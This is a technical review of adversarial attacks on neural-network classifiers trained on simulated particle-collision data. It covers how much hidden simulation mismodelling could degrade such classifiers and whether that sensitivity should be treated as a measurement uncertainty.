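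The fractions must also come from simulated events, which include only the backgrounds that physicists thought to simulate. After selecting the seven candidates, Abbasi's group learned of results suggesting that neutrino collisions produce more charm particles than the group had assumed, and added a background of 0.08 events to account for them. MiniFool might behave differently on another kind of background than it does on simulated electron neutrinos.

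### What the assumed errors leave out

MiniFool's results depend on the measurement errors it is given, and a flat percentage is a crude estimate of them. A sensor that records 4 photoelectrons has a counting error of about 2, the square root of 4, because photons arrive at random, but the two-pixel example assumed an error of 0.4. For a pixel with 400 photoelectrons, the counting error is 20 and the assumed one is 40. A flat 10% therefore understates the random error of dim pixels and overstates that of bright ones. MiniFool also sums over the inputs as if their errors were independent, which is wrong for sensors with a shared calibration and for pairs of inputs like DeepJet's two $\chi^2$ values. A $\chi^2$ that includes the correlations between errors would penalize changes that make correlated inputs contradict each other, but it requires an estimate of those correlations.

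Computing time is a practical limit. The DeepJet test could run 1,000 steps for only 200 jets, and MiniFool's developers say its slow minimisation restricts its use during training to fairly small samples.

Because MiniFool treats each event separately, it can also move the same input in the same direction in every event. If a higher jet momentum always makes an event look more like a top quark, the attack may raise the momentum of 10,000 events by one measurement error each. Each change is plausible alone, but together they shift the sample average by a full error, whereas independent errors would shift it by only about a hundredth of an error. Flek and colleagues criticise MiniFool for this in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics*, because such shifts visibly distort the distributions of single variables. Their own attack penalises them.

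The criticism is fair for random errors but less so for calibration errors, which shift all events in the same direction. But a calibration error would affect signal and background alike, while the attack can raise the momentum in one class and lower it in the other. Limits on single events cannot prevent this. Bechtle and colleagues instead limit how much the attack may change the dataset as a whole.

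## Why are networks trained on simulated collisions vulnerable?

Physicists check a simulation by comparing large samples of simulated and real events, because collisions are random and no simulated event corresponds to a particular real one. An attack on a physics classifier can therefore go unnoticed as long as the altered sample still resembles the original overall. Networks that take in hundreds of measurements are the most vulnerable, because they learn much of what they know from combinations of inputs that these comparisons leave out.

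### What physicists check

In *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2024), which runs one of the main detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, calls simulated data a "useful, but limited approximation" of real data. Physicists can measure some of the simulation's errors directly, for example by calibrating the detector's response to one kind of particle at a time. Other errors are harder to measure. For example, programs such as Pythia and Herwig differ in how they model the step in which quarks and gluons turn into the particles that a detector records. Analysts commonly run two of these programs and use the difference between the results as the uncertainty. Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, doubt that one such difference can cover every way a simulation of hundreds of quantities could be wrong.

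Analysts next compare single variables and linear correlations between simulation and real data in control regions. They sometimes add a few two-dimensional histograms and usually compare the distribution of the classifier's output as well. They don't look at real data in the signal region until they have fixed the analysis, so that the result can't influence their choices.

Comparing single variables and linear correlations misses some simulation errors. Suppose that in real events a variable $u$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and a second variable $v$ always equals $u^2$. A faulty simulation draws $u$ and $v$ independently, each from the correct distribution. The histograms of both variables match the real ones, and the linear correlation is zero in both samples because each value of $v$ occurs equally often with a positive and a negative $u$. Yet nearly every simulated event is impossible,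 because its $v$ does not equal $u^2$.

A plot of $u$ against $v$ would expose this error at once, but the number of such plots grows quickly with the number of inputs, and some patterns involve three variables or more:

| Inputs to the classifier | Pairs of inputs | Groups of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 |
| 87 | 3,741 | 105,995 |
| 192 | 18,336 | 1,161,280 |

Older classifiers used a few quantities that physicists had designed, such as the mass of a jet, and analysts could validate each one. Newer taggers take the momentum and direction of every particle in the jet, which comes to about 200 numbers for an average jet in the ATLAS study. These numbers contain at least as much information as the designed quantities, which can all be calculated from them. If a network trained on the particles does better, the improvement comes from patterns that the designed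 quantities miss, which are also the ones physicists have validated least.

### The 2019 attack on a jet tagger

Nachman and Shimmin described this risk in 2019 and measured it on simulated jets. Their signal was jets from Z bosons that decay to two quarks, and their background was ordinary jets from quarks and gluons. They trained two networks on the same jets. The low-level network received the momentum transverse to the beam and two angles for up to 64 particles per jet. The high-level network reduced each jet to four quantities, including its mass and a measure of whether it has two cores. The low-level network reached an AUC of 0.88 and the high-level one 0.79.

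They expressed the damage as a loss of discovery significance. If a search expects $S$ signal events and a much larger number $B$ of background events, the signal should stand out by about $S/\sqrt{B}$ standard deviations. A classifier that keeps a fraction $\epsilon_S$ of the signal and $\epsilon_B$ of the background multiplies that significance by $\epsilon_S/\sqrt{\epsilon_B}$. For instance, keeping 50% of the signal and 4% of the background gives a factor of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. At their best thresholds, the low-level network achieved a factor of about 2.5 and the high-level network about 1.5.

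The first attack was a repeated sign step that made signal jets look like background. Each of ten steps changed a particle's momentum by 0.1% and its angles by 0.001, so the total change was at most about 1% in momentum and 0.01 in angle. The significance factor of both networks fell by about 30%. The best threshold for the high-level network also moved, so using the threshold chosen with the original simulation would have given a worse result than using no classifier.

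Nachman and Shimmin considered this attack too artificial, because it altered only signal jets and had no limits on quantities that physicists can check. For the second attack they trained another network, $g$, that takes any jet $J$ and returns an altered jet $g(J)$, with changes of at most about 2% in momentum and 0.02 in angle. The same $g$ alters signal and background, as a real mismodelling would. On signal jets, training rewards $g$ for making the classifier $f$ answer "background". On background jets, it minimises

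$$\lambda_{\text{cls}}\big(f(J)-f(g(J))\big)^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i \big(O_i(J)-O_i(g(J))\big)^2,$$

where the $O_i$ are the jet's mass and transverse momentum, and the $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts. This penalty imitates the control region, since it discourages any change that a comparison of background jets would reveal.

One test of whether an analyst would notice the attack treated altered background jets as real data and compared them with the unaltered simulation, in a control region of classifier scores where little signal was expected. The $\chi^2$ per degree of freedom should be about 1 if the two samples differ only by chance. It was 14.7/14 for the classifier's output, 25.0/40 for momentum and 37.8/40 for mass, so the simulation appeared to be correct. But the significance of a real signal was about 25% lower than the analyst would have expected when using the low-level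 network, and about 15% lower when using the high-level one. A search would need almost 1.8 times as much data to make up for a 25% loss.

The attack noticeably distorted the mass distribution of the signal jets. Physicists' checks missed this because the control region contains hardly any signal. The checks are therefore limited by where physicists look as well as by which patterns they test.

The low-level network probably remained the better classifier, since a quarter off 2.5 is about 1.9, while 15% off 1.5 is about 1.3. The larger problem is that the analyst would overstate the sensitivity of the search and might rule out a particle that exists. When Nachman and Shimmin stopped training the low-level network as soon as it matched the high-level one, the attack hardly affected it, although a few runs with other random starting weights did not follow this trend. They suspect that the extra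 performance depends on information that small changes easily disturb. The ATLAS study found a similar pattern without using an attack. When it shifted particle momenta and directions by their known uncertainties, the most accurate taggers had the largest estimated errors.

Nachman and Shimmin compare their attacker to a demon that intervenes between the collision and the detector, and say that no such demon exists. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the harm that realistic errors could do, and a stronger attack might raise that limit. For example, their $g$ could not add particles to a jet or split one particle into two, although these processes are difficult to simulate. They also limited the changes to each jet separately, and suggested that later attacks might instead limit the change to the dataset as a whole.

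### Shuffling values between events

The Random Distribution Shuffle Attack does this without using gradients. Flek and colleagues introduced it in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations*, and it works as follows:

1. Make a finely binned histogram of each input over the whole dataset.
2. Choose at random which inputs of an event to replace, for example ten of 87.
3. Draw a new value for each of these inputs from its histogram, so that common values come up often and rare ones seldom.
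4. Submit the altered event to the network. If the answer has changed, keep the event.
5. Otherwise draw again, up to 100 times.

Suppose two inputs are both high in half of the events and both low in the other half. After the attack redraws each input independently, each is still high half of the time, but half of the events now combine a high value with a low one, which never happened before. A network that relies on the two inputs agreeing can misclassify these events.

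To measure how much a histogram has changed, Flek and his co-authors use the Jensen-Shannon distance

$$D_{\text{JS}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(q\,\|\,m)}, \qquad D(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k},$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of events in bin $k$ before and after the attack, and $m$ is the average of $p$ and $q$. The distance is 0 for identical histograms and 0.83 for histograms with no overlap. If two bins each hold half of the events and the attack moves a tenth of all events from one to the other, the distance is 0.07.

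On two physics tasks, with 8 and 87 inputs, the average distance was of order 0.01. LowProFool, an attack on tabular data that keeps the change to each input small, fooled a similar share of events but typically changed the histograms two to ten times as much. Saala's slides on the same project, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in High Energy Physics*, also compare the shuffle attack with projected gradient descent. A $\chi^2$ test on the single-variable distributions gave a p-value of zero for projected gradient descent at every budget he tried, so an ordinary histogram comparison would have detected it.

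The histograms after shuffling differ slightly from the originals, probably because the attack keeps only the draws that succeed, which are not a fair sample. Changing more inputs fools the network more often but moves each event further from its starting point. If the attack redraws all 87 inputs, every correlation between them disappears and nothing of the original event is left. Because the histograms mix both classes, the new event has no correct label, and a changed answer is not really a mistake. Results with only a few redrawn inputs are therefore more informative.

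A full shuffle would also fail the standard comparison, because analysts check pairwise correlations. The attack is therefore more useful as a source of difficult test data, and a 2025 competition on robust classifiers for particle physics used it that way. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution* (Stefanopoulos and Voskou, 2025) describes the winning entry, which had a combined accuracy of 80% on altered and unaltered events.

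### CONSERVAttack

Bechtle and colleagues designed CONSERVAttack to preserve the correlations too. It measures their change by

$$\Delta_F = \frac{\|C_{\text{adv}} - C_{\text{clean}}\|_F}{\|C_{\text{clean}}\|_F},$$

where $C$ is the table of linear correlations between all pairs of inputs, before and after the attack. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For two inputs whose correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.4, $\Delta_F$ is 0.09.

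The attack runs on a whole dataset at once:

1. Compute the input gradient for each event and keep only its signs.
2. List possible new values for each input in the direction that raises the loss. In the test on Higgs-boson events, the smallest change and the spacing between candidates were both 0.0005.
3. Calculate how much each candidate would change the histogram of that input over the whole dataset, and how much it would change the correlation table.
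4. Choose the candidate with the smallest $\alpha D_{\text{JS}} + \beta \Delta_F$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two distortions. Make no change if every candidate exceeds a preset limit.
5. Repeat ten times. Leave an event alone once the network misclassifies it, but continue to count it in the histograms and correlations.

The attack uses the network only for the signs in step 1 and the test for success in step 5. Among the candidates, it picks the one that disturbs the dataset least, even if another would raise the loss more. The bookkeeping takes little computation because changing one value moves one event between two histogram bins, and the program can update the correlations without going through the other events again.

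### A disc inside a ring

Bechtle's group illustrate the attack with two classes of points in a plane. The signal is a round cloud centred on the origin, and the background is a ring around it. The coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ are not linearly correlated in either class. The attack moves background points into the signal cloud.

In principle, an attack could do this without leaving any trace in the histograms or the correlation. Take eight made-up background events on a ring of radius 1:

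| | Positions $(x_1, x_2)$ | Values of each coordinate | Events at the centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | Two each at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) | −1 twice, 0 four times, 1 twice | 0 |
| After | One each at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), four at (0, 0) | −1 twice, 0 four times, 1 twice | 4 |

The change leaves the histogram of each coordinate the same and the linear correlation at zero, but it puts half of the background in the middle of the signal. A ring event at the top has an $x_1$ typical of the signal, and one at the side has a typical $x_2$, so an event that combines these two values looks like signal.

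CONSERVAttack did less well on the actual toy data. It fooled the classifier on 35.4% of background events, and Bechtle and colleagues call the changes to the histograms "quite prominent". Each histogram kept its general shape, with a dip between two peaks, but the peaks were smaller. Most of the points it moved came from near the axes, as in the made-up example.

The researchers attribute the visible changes to the small number of inputs, since the whole change has to be made in two variables. The direction of the moves probably matters too. In the example with eight events, four points move outwards to compensate for the four that move inwards. CONSERVAttack moves inputs only in the direction that raises the loss, which is mostly inwards for a ring event, so it can do little to compensate this way.

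### Results on simulated collisions

Bechtle and colleagues ran the attack ten times on each of two tasks, training a new network each time. One task was to distinguish Higgs-boson events from background, and the other was to distinguish top-quark jets from W-boson jets.

| | Higgs task | Top-quark against W jets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | 30 | 87 |
| Mean fooling ratio | 0.89 | 0.675 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over inputs | Below 0.02 in nine of ten runs | 0.045 on average |
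| Change in the correlations, $\Delta_F$ | Below 0.2 | 0.182 on average |

The attack fooled the Higgs network far more often than the toy classifier while changing the histograms only slightly. The 87-input network was harder to fool and its histograms changed more, so more inputs don't necessarily make an attack easier. The two tasks also used different attack settings.

Whether an analyst would see these distortions depends on the number of events. In the two-bin histogram, a distance of 0.02 corresponds to moving 2.8% of the events from one bin to the other. With 1,000 simulated and 1,000 real events, chance typically produces a difference of 2.2%, so the shift would be hard to see. With 100,000 of each, chance produces only 0.2%, and the shift would be obvious. The number of events matters in the same way for the correlations. For 30 inputs, $\Delta_F = 0.2$ means that a typical correlation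 coefficient has changed by at least 0.037. The statistical error on a small coefficient is about 0.03 with 1,000 events and 0.003 with 100,000.

Bechtle and colleagues describe the changes as within the expected uncertainties, but they set no statistical threshold and judge the agreement by looking at histograms and correlation tables. That is reasonable for small samples, but in a large one an analyst would miss the changes only if the calibration uncertainties were wide enough to cover them. The group also found that the attack gets weaker with fewer events, because each altered event then has a larger effect on the totals. In a real analysis, however, more events also make the checks stricter, while the attack's limits stay fixed.

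In one variant, the attack had to respect the histograms and correlations only in a control region, defined by a cut on the reconstructed mass, the variable that best separates signal from background on its own. On the other side of the cut, the attack could change events without limit, and it changed nearly all of the network's answers. This result reveals little about the network, because unlimited changes can turn any event into any other. The fooling ratio was noticeably lower in the control region and nearly 0.8 over all events. The Jensen-Shannon distance in the control region was about 0.05, more than twice the value in the main test.

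Another variant replaced the linear correlation with the distance correlation, which is zero only if two variables are completely independent. An attack under this limit can't freely exploit curved relations such as the one between $u$ and $u^2$. Computing the distance correlation requires comparing every event with every other, so the researchers made only 1,000 adversarial test events. The fooling ratio was well below that of the original method with an equally small sample. Checking for non-linear relations appears to make the attack less effective, though it still succeeded on some events. The two versions also had different step sizes and limits, which may explain part of the difference.

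### Do real simulations contain such errors?

These experiments start from simulated events and search for changes that the checks would miss. None of them found such an error by comparing a simulation with nature. A simulation's errors don't follow the network's gradient, and the experiments with random noise on images showed that a change unrelated to the gradient has to be much larger than an adversarial one to flip a classifier's answer.

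Simulation errors are systematic rather than random. If a program gets the way quarks and gluons form jets slightly wrong, the error affects the same patterns that a tagger uses to tell jets apart. An error also doesn't need to match one network's exact weights to cause mistakes. In the Higgs task, adversarial events made against one network fooled separately trained networks of the same design about 70% of the time on average, although that figure includes each network's own adversarial events. This makes it more plausible that a simulation error could fool a network by accident, but the experiments don't measure how likely that is.

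Some of the altered events are also impossible. Of the 30 inputs in the Higgs task, 13 are quantities that analysts calculate from the other 17, such as masses computed from momenta. CONSERVAttack doesn't recalculate them, so it can change a mass without changing the momenta, which no simulation could do. Preserving the linear correlations limits such contradictions over the whole dataset but doesn't rule them out in single events. The fooling ratio of 0.89 is therefore probably too high a limit on the effect of mismodelling. The jet task has less of this problem, since its inputs are the momenta and angles of individual particles.

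CONSERVAttack also doesn't limit changes in the classifier's output, which analysts usually compare between simulation and real data in control regions. If the network changed its answer on most events there, the two histograms of its scores would look very different. Nachman and Shimmin did limit the change in output for background jets, so their loss of 25% is a better estimate of the damage an attack could do without failing that check. However, they preserved only two of the jet's properties, and an attack that had to pass every check at once might do less damage than either of these. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics*, Flek and colleagues add the restriction that changes stay within measurement errors, and their altered events still measurably worsened a classifier that separates top-quark from W-boson pairs.

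Bechtle's group trained a second network to recognise their adversarial events, and it classified real CMS collisions as unaltered almost as often as simulated ones. Real events therefore don't look like events altered by this attack, though they could differ from the simulation in other ways that the second network wasn't trained to detect.

Measuring the tagger's efficiency on real data is a more general safeguard. Physicists select real events whose jets they can identify by other means and count how many the tagger accepts. The ATLAS Collaboration defines the scale factor as the efficiency in simulation divided by the efficiency in real data. If a tagger accepts 50% of simulated top-quark jets but only 45% of real ones, the scale factor is 1.11, and analysts correct their predictions accordingly. The measurement detects a loss of efficiency whichever combination of inputs caused it, so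 it can reveal errors that the histograms miss. But it applies only to events similar to those measured, and physicists have to repeat it for every new tagger. As of the 2024 ATLAS study, they had done so for only a few of the taggers that take individual particles as inputs.

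## Should physicists count this sensitivity as a measurement uncertainty?

Physicists usually estimate a classifier's error by shifting its inputs for one known source of error at a time, but an attack can shift all of them together in a particularly damaging combination. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics*, Flek and colleagues run an attack that stays within the measurement errors and propose using the resulting loss to estimate an uncertainty that the usual checks miss.

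### An attack that respects the measurement errors

The attack is a version of projected gradient descent. It starts from an original event $x$ and searches for an altered event $x'$ that maximises

$$J(x', y) \;-\; \lambda_{\chi^2}\,\chi^2(x, x') \;-\; \lambda_\Delta\,\langle z_i^2\rangle, \qquad z_i = \frac{x'_i - x_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad |z_i| \le 3,$$

where $J$ is the classifier's loss and $\sigma_i$ is the assumed error of input $i$. A jet with a transverse momentum of 100 GeV has an assumed error of 2%, or 2 GeV, so the attack can move it only to values between 94 and 106 GeV. An angle of 1 radian can change by at most 0.003.

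The $\chi^2$ term compares the histogram of each input before and after the attack, and lowers the objective when they differ. The last term is the average squared change in units of error. Flek and colleagues want it to discourage one-sided shifts as well as large ones, but it depends only on the size of the changes. Raising an input by one unit of error in every event gives the same penalty as raising it by that amount in half of the events and lowering it by that amount in the other half. Only the histogram term can penalize these two cases differently.

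The attack also takes smaller steps as an input moves away from its original value. It multiplies each step by $e^{-z_i^2/2}$, which is 0.61 when the input has moved by one error and 0.14 when it has moved by two, so few inputs are likely to get near the limit of three errors.

### Three classifiers under attack

The researchers trained three networks on simulated events of different kinds:

| Task | Network | Inputs | Adjustable constants | Training and test data |
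| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-quark pairs or W-boson pairs | Fully connected | 12 per event | About 7,000 | 100,000 events |
| Quark jet or gluon jet | Graph network, which compares each track with its neighbours | 6 per track, up to 50 tracks | About 100,000 | 50,000 jets |
| Missing transverse energy above or below 60 GeV | Transformer, which compares every track with every other | 4 per track | About 400,000 | 150,000 events |

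A neutrino that escapes the detector leaves an imbalance in momentum perpendicular to the beam, called missing transverse energy. For each task, Flek and colleagues also wrote a few simple threshold cuts. For example, they accepted an event as a top-quark pair if it had more than two jets, with the leading jet above 60 GeV and the next above 40 GeV. They then set each network's threshold so that it rejected the same share of background as the cuts.

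The attack changed the networks' answers on 2 to 3% of events. The table gives the signal efficiency, which is the share of signal events that a classifier keeps:

| Task | Network, original events | Network, altered events | Network's loss | Loss in AUC | Loss for the cuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-quark or W pairs | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.020 ± 0.005 | 0.027 | 0.000 ± 0.004 |
| Quark or gluon jet | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.013 ± 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.008 ± 0.005 |
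| Missing energy | 0.490 | 0.480 | 0.011 ± 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.004 ± 0.003 |

(The last loss in efficiency is 0.011 because of rounding.) The quoted errors are calculated as if the original and altered samples were independent. Both samples come from the same events, so the true error on each difference is probably smaller.

The cuts lost little, but the comparison favours them because the researchers tested them on events altered to fool the networks and did not attack the cuts themselves. A 61 GeV jet, for example, would fail a 60 GeV cut if it lost only 1.7%, which is less than one assumed error. The quark-gluon cuts are barely better than guessing, since they keep 57% of quark jets and 51% of gluon jets. One of their conditions has no effect, because it requires a quantity that cannot exceed 1 to be below 2.5. The top-quark cuts are a stronger baseline and lost nothing, but they keep only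 39% of the signal, while the network keeps 58% at the same nominal background rejection even under attack.

The smallest network lost the most performance. Flek and colleagues suggest that it relies on a few dominant inputs, while the larger networks base their decisions on many tracks. This is plausible, but the three networks also differ in task, inputs, training data and assumed errors, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of network size.

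In most comparisons of several taggers on one task, however, the more accurate taggers are also more sensitive. In the ATLAS Collaboration's study of top-quark jets, the most accurate tagger, ParticleNet, accepted one background jet in 156 while keeping half of the signal, compared with one in 47 for a tagger using 15 designed quantities. Among the taggers that used individual particles, the more accurate ones tended to have larger uncertainties. *The Pareto Frontier of Resilient Jet Tagging* (2025) similarly reports that the AUC of more accurate taggers tends to change more between Pythia and Herwig jets. The number of constants doesn't explain the ATLAS result either. ParticleNet was more sensitive than an energy flow network that has more constants but is designed to limit the influence of low-momentum particles.

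### What a loss of 0.020 does to a measurement

Suppose a collider produces 10,000 top-quark pairs that reach the classifier, and the simulation predicts that the classifier will keep 6,000. If real events differed from simulated ones in the same way the altered events do, the classifier would keep 5,800. A physicist who divided 5,800 by the simulated efficiency of 0.600 would get 9,667 pairs, 3.3% too few. The example ignores the background, which the attack also changes.

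The random counting error on 5,800 events is about 76 events, or 1.3%, so a 3.3% shift matters here. In a selection of 100 events, the counting error would be 10% and would hide the shift. The effect also depends on the size of the other uncertainties, because independent errors add in quadrature. A 3.3% term raises a total uncertainty of 2% to 3.9%, but raises a total of 5% only to 6.0%.

### Why the fooling ratio is 3% and not 89%

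CONSERVAttack, which limits only the change to the dataset as a whole, had a mean fooling ratio of 0.89 on the Higgs task. Under such limits, one jet can move from 50 to 100 GeV if another event takes its place in the histogram. Flek's attack can change a 50 GeV jet by 3 GeV at most, so it can usually flip only events that are already close to the decision boundary. Most of the events that changed class were near the threshold. The different tasks and networks may also explain part of the difference between the two fooling ratios.

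The altered events are also much harder to recognise. Flek and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to tell original top-quark events from altered ones, and its AUC was 0.495 ± 0.002, no better than guessing. Bechtle and colleagues, however, trained a detector that recognised most CONSERVAttack events. When they counted only the events it missed, the fooling ratio on the Higgs task fell from about 70% to between 5 and 8%.

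A large sample can reveal a change even when the AUC is near 0.5. Suppose the classifier keeps 60% of original top-quark events and 58% of altered ones at the same threshold. Using this keep-or-reject decision to tell the two samples apart gives an AUC of 0.51, barely better than guessing. But with 10,000 real top-quark events, the statistical error on the efficiency is 0.005, so a drop of 0.020 would be clearly detectable.

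### Is it an upper bound?

Flek and colleagues describe the loss as a conservative estimate, and it may well be larger than the loss a detector would cause by accident. But it isn't the largest loss possible within the assumed errors, because the attack may not find the worst case. When the researchers replaced the objective with one based on the Carlini-Wagner attack, the top-quark classifier's efficiency fell by 0.028 instead of 0.020, which would shift the measured number of pairs by 4.7% instead of 3.3%. They consider the two results compatible within statistical errors, but an analyst would still have to choose one.

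The assumed errors also affect the answer. In the missing-energy task, Flek and colleagues allow an error of 4% on a track's momentum along one axis perpendicular to the beam and only 0.1% along the other, to avoid artificially distorting the momentum balance. But the detector measures both directions in much the same way, and a different choice of axes would give each track different allowed changes. The limit of three errors and the weights of the two penalties are further choices.

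### Can retraining remove the uncertainty?

Training on original and altered events together removed most of the loss. The retrained networks' efficiency on altered events differed from that on original events by +0.010, −0.004 and +0.008 for the three tasks, with errors of about 0.005. On original events, the quark-gluon tagger improved from 0.794 to 0.806 after retraining, while the missing-energy classifier fell from 0.490 to 0.480.

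These figures probably overstate the gain in robustness, because the altered events in the test were built to fool the original networks. A new attack on a retrained network might expose other weaknesses. Making a classifier insensitive to one kind of error also does not make the error itself smaller.

Ghosh and Nachman (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, demonstrated the second problem with classifiers that separate W-boson jets from ordinary ones. They trained one classifier normally on Pythia jets and another so that a second network could not use the classifier's output to distinguish Pythia jets from Herwig jets. Physicists also call this adversarial training, but it involves no adversarial examples. At a signal efficiency of 10%, the difference in background rejection between Pythia and Herwig was about 40% for the first classifier and 20% for the second.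 Ghosh and Nachman then tested both on jets from Sherpa, a third simulation program not used in training. The difference between Pythia and Sherpa was nearly the same for both classifiers.

An analyst with only Pythia and Herwig would have concluded that the uncertainty had halved. In their other example, the researchers trained a classifier to ignore an arbitrary scale in the theoretical calculation. The estimated uncertainty fell by a factor of two or more, but the gap to a more precise calculation stayed about the same or grew. The classifier's overall performance also fell by about half. *Functional anatomy of Pythia-Herwig differences with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) repeats the warning for newer attempts to remove simulator differences. The warning applies equally to Flek's retrained networks, whose small remaining loss measures only their response to that one attack.

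### How much do real simulators disagree?

An attack searches for a damaging change, whereas Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa differ because their developers modelled the same physics differently. Butter, Dillon and colleagues (2022), in *Performance versus Resilience in Modern Quark-Gluon Tagging*, trained a version of ParticleNet on quark and gluon jets from each program and tested it on all three:

| AUC | Trained on Pythia | Trained on Sherpa | Trained on Herwig |
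| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested on Pythia | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.886 |
| Tested on Sherpa | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Tested on Herwig | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.833 |

Someone who trained a tagger on Pythia and trusted the simulation would expect an AUC of 0.900. If nature resembled Herwig, the tagger would reach only 0.804. Training on Herwig instead would recover 0.029 of the 0.096 difference. The remaining 0.067 is lost because quark and gluon jets are more alike in Herwig than in Pythia.

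The loss of 0.096 is eight times the 0.012 loss that Flek's attack caused in the quark-gluon tagger. The two studies used different jets and networks, and Butter's group left out the detector, which could blur some of the differences between simulators. Even so, the gap is large, probably because Flek's attack changes the momentum and direction of the recorded tracks but can't add or remove any. The most important known difference between the simulators is the number of particles in a gluon jet, which typically peaks at about 40 in Herwig and between 45 and 50 in Pythia. The attack can't produce this difference, so its result is not an upper bound on the loss from mismodelling in general.

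The number of particles is also the most useful quantity for telling quark jets from gluon jets. Butter and colleagues conclude that training a tagger to ignore the difference between Pythia and Herwig would remove its best feature and make it useless. *Quarks and gluons in the Lund plane* (2021) finds a milder conflict, in which discarding more of a jet's low-momentum radiation makes taggers less dependent on the simulation but also less accurate.

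Butter's group proposes a compromise. A classifier estimates how much more likely each Herwig jet is under Pythia than under Herwig, and the tagger trains on Herwig jets weighted by $w^r$, where $w$ is this ratio. At $r=0$ these are ordinary Herwig jets, and at $r=1$ they imitate Pythia jets. Physicists can choose $r$ using calibration data, then vary it to see how much the result depends on the choice. When Sherpa jets stood in for real data, values near 1 gave the best separation, but values near 0 gave more accurate probabilities because a tagger trained on Pythia was overconfident on Sherpa jets. Varying $r$ between 0.5 and 1 changed the performance less than repeating the training did, yet there was still a significant gap between these taggers and one trained on Sherpa itself, so this estimate of the uncertainty can also be too small.

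### Errors that physicists already count

A 2% error on a jet's momentum may be the detector's resolution, a random error that differs from jet to jet. The detector simulation already includes this error, so Flek's events had it before the attack began. Physicists don't know exactly how far the simulated resolution differs from the real one, but the difference should be smaller than the resolution itself. Adding changes as large as the full resolution would count some of the random error twice.

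The 2% may instead be the tolerance on the energy scale, which physicists already vary up and down. An error in that scale shifts all similar jets the same way, and Flek's attack penalises shared shifts. In the ATLAS study, the energy scale was the largest calorimeter uncertainty at every jet momentum, so the attack suppresses an important kind of real error. It instead changes each event separately, following the network's gradient, which no known detector fault does.

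A fault that depends on several quantities at once could more closely resemble an adversarial perturbation. Calorimeters sometimes record one particle as two clusters of energy, or two particles as one cluster, and the chance of this depends on how crowded the jet is. The ATLAS Collaboration assumed that the effect on its taggers was negligible. Assumptions like this are the best reason to test for errors missing from the usual list of uncertainties, though we can't infer the size of those errors from them.

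The ATLAS Collaboration also checked its usual variations against real data for the tagger that uses 15 designed quantities. The variations give an upper limit on the difference in efficiency between simulation and real data, and the measured difference was below that limit at every jet momentum tested, from 350 to 1,000 GeV. That tagger therefore needed no additional adversarial term, but the result may not extend to taggers that use individual particles. The collaboration warns that such variations can exaggerate some errors and miss others.

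### A worst case has no standard deviation

Physicists usually include a systematic uncertainty in a fit as a nuisance parameter, such as the energy scale. The fit can adjust this parameter, but adds a penalty that grows with the parameter's distance from its expected value, measured in standard deviations. The penalty requires a probability for each possible shift, which a worst-case search doesn't provide.

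If an analyst enters the 3.3% from the top-quark example as one standard deviation, the fit assumes that larger shifts happen about a third of the time, which makes no sense if 3.3% was meant as a limit. If every shift between −3.3% and +3.3% is equally likely, the standard deviation is 1.9%, but the attack doesn't show that they are. It also doesn't show whether the errors in two ranges of jet momentum rise together, which must be specified in the fit. The shift is also specific to one network, so another network applied to the same collisions would have a different one.

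Nachman and Shimmin treat a successful attack only as an upper limit and a reason to examine the network more closely. They also argue that if a network withstands the attack, physicists can ignore mismodelling of that kind. That conclusion depends on the attack being strong, and an attack weakened by penalties on visible changes may fail only because of those penalties.

Bechtle and colleagues also put investigation first. They compare the fooling ratio that remains after their detector removes the events it flags with the known physical uncertainties. If the ratio is no larger, and the detector flags the same share of real and simulated events, they add no uncertainty. Otherwise they look for a physical cause, and consider an extra uncertainty only if they find none. Investigating first is sensible, but the fooling ratio and the physical uncertainties are different quantities. If 250 events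 leave the selected sample and 250 others enter it, the fooling ratio rises although the number of selected events stays the same. The change in efficiency that Flek's group reports is closer to what a measurement needs.

For known processes such as top-quark pairs, the scale factors that physicists measure on real events are better than any of these estimates. Searches for new particles have no real signal events to measure, so an attack can be more useful there. A loss of 2 or 3% would rarely matter in a search that expects few events. The loss of about 30% in significance from Nachman and Shimmin's first attack would matter, and physicists could then choose a less sensitive tagger before they look at the data.

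## Do classifiers of other physics data fail in the same way?

Researchers have fooled networks that detect gravitational waves, networks that recognise phases of matter, and networks that run on simulated quantum computers. Fewer such tests exist than for collider data, and some report only a few examples. But in several of these fields, physicists can calculate the right answer for an altered input without a network, so they can check whether an attack caused a mistake.

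### Gravitational waves from noise

Merging black holes send out gravitational waves, which stretch and squeeze space. The two LIGO detectors record this as strain, the relative change in the length of their arms. A merger produces a chirp, an oscillation that rises in pitch and strength and is often weaker than the detector noise. The standard search method, matched filtering, multiplies the strain by a simulated waveform, sums the products over time, and repeats this for many waveforms. This takes a lot of computation, so several groups have trained networks to flag possible mergers quickly.

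Gebhard, Kilbertus and colleagues describe one such network in *Convolutional neural networks* (2019). It uses two seconds of strain data from both detectors to give each moment a score between 0 and 1. When the researchers added simulated mergers to real LIGO recordings, the network found about 89% of them and raised a false alarm about every 20 minutes.

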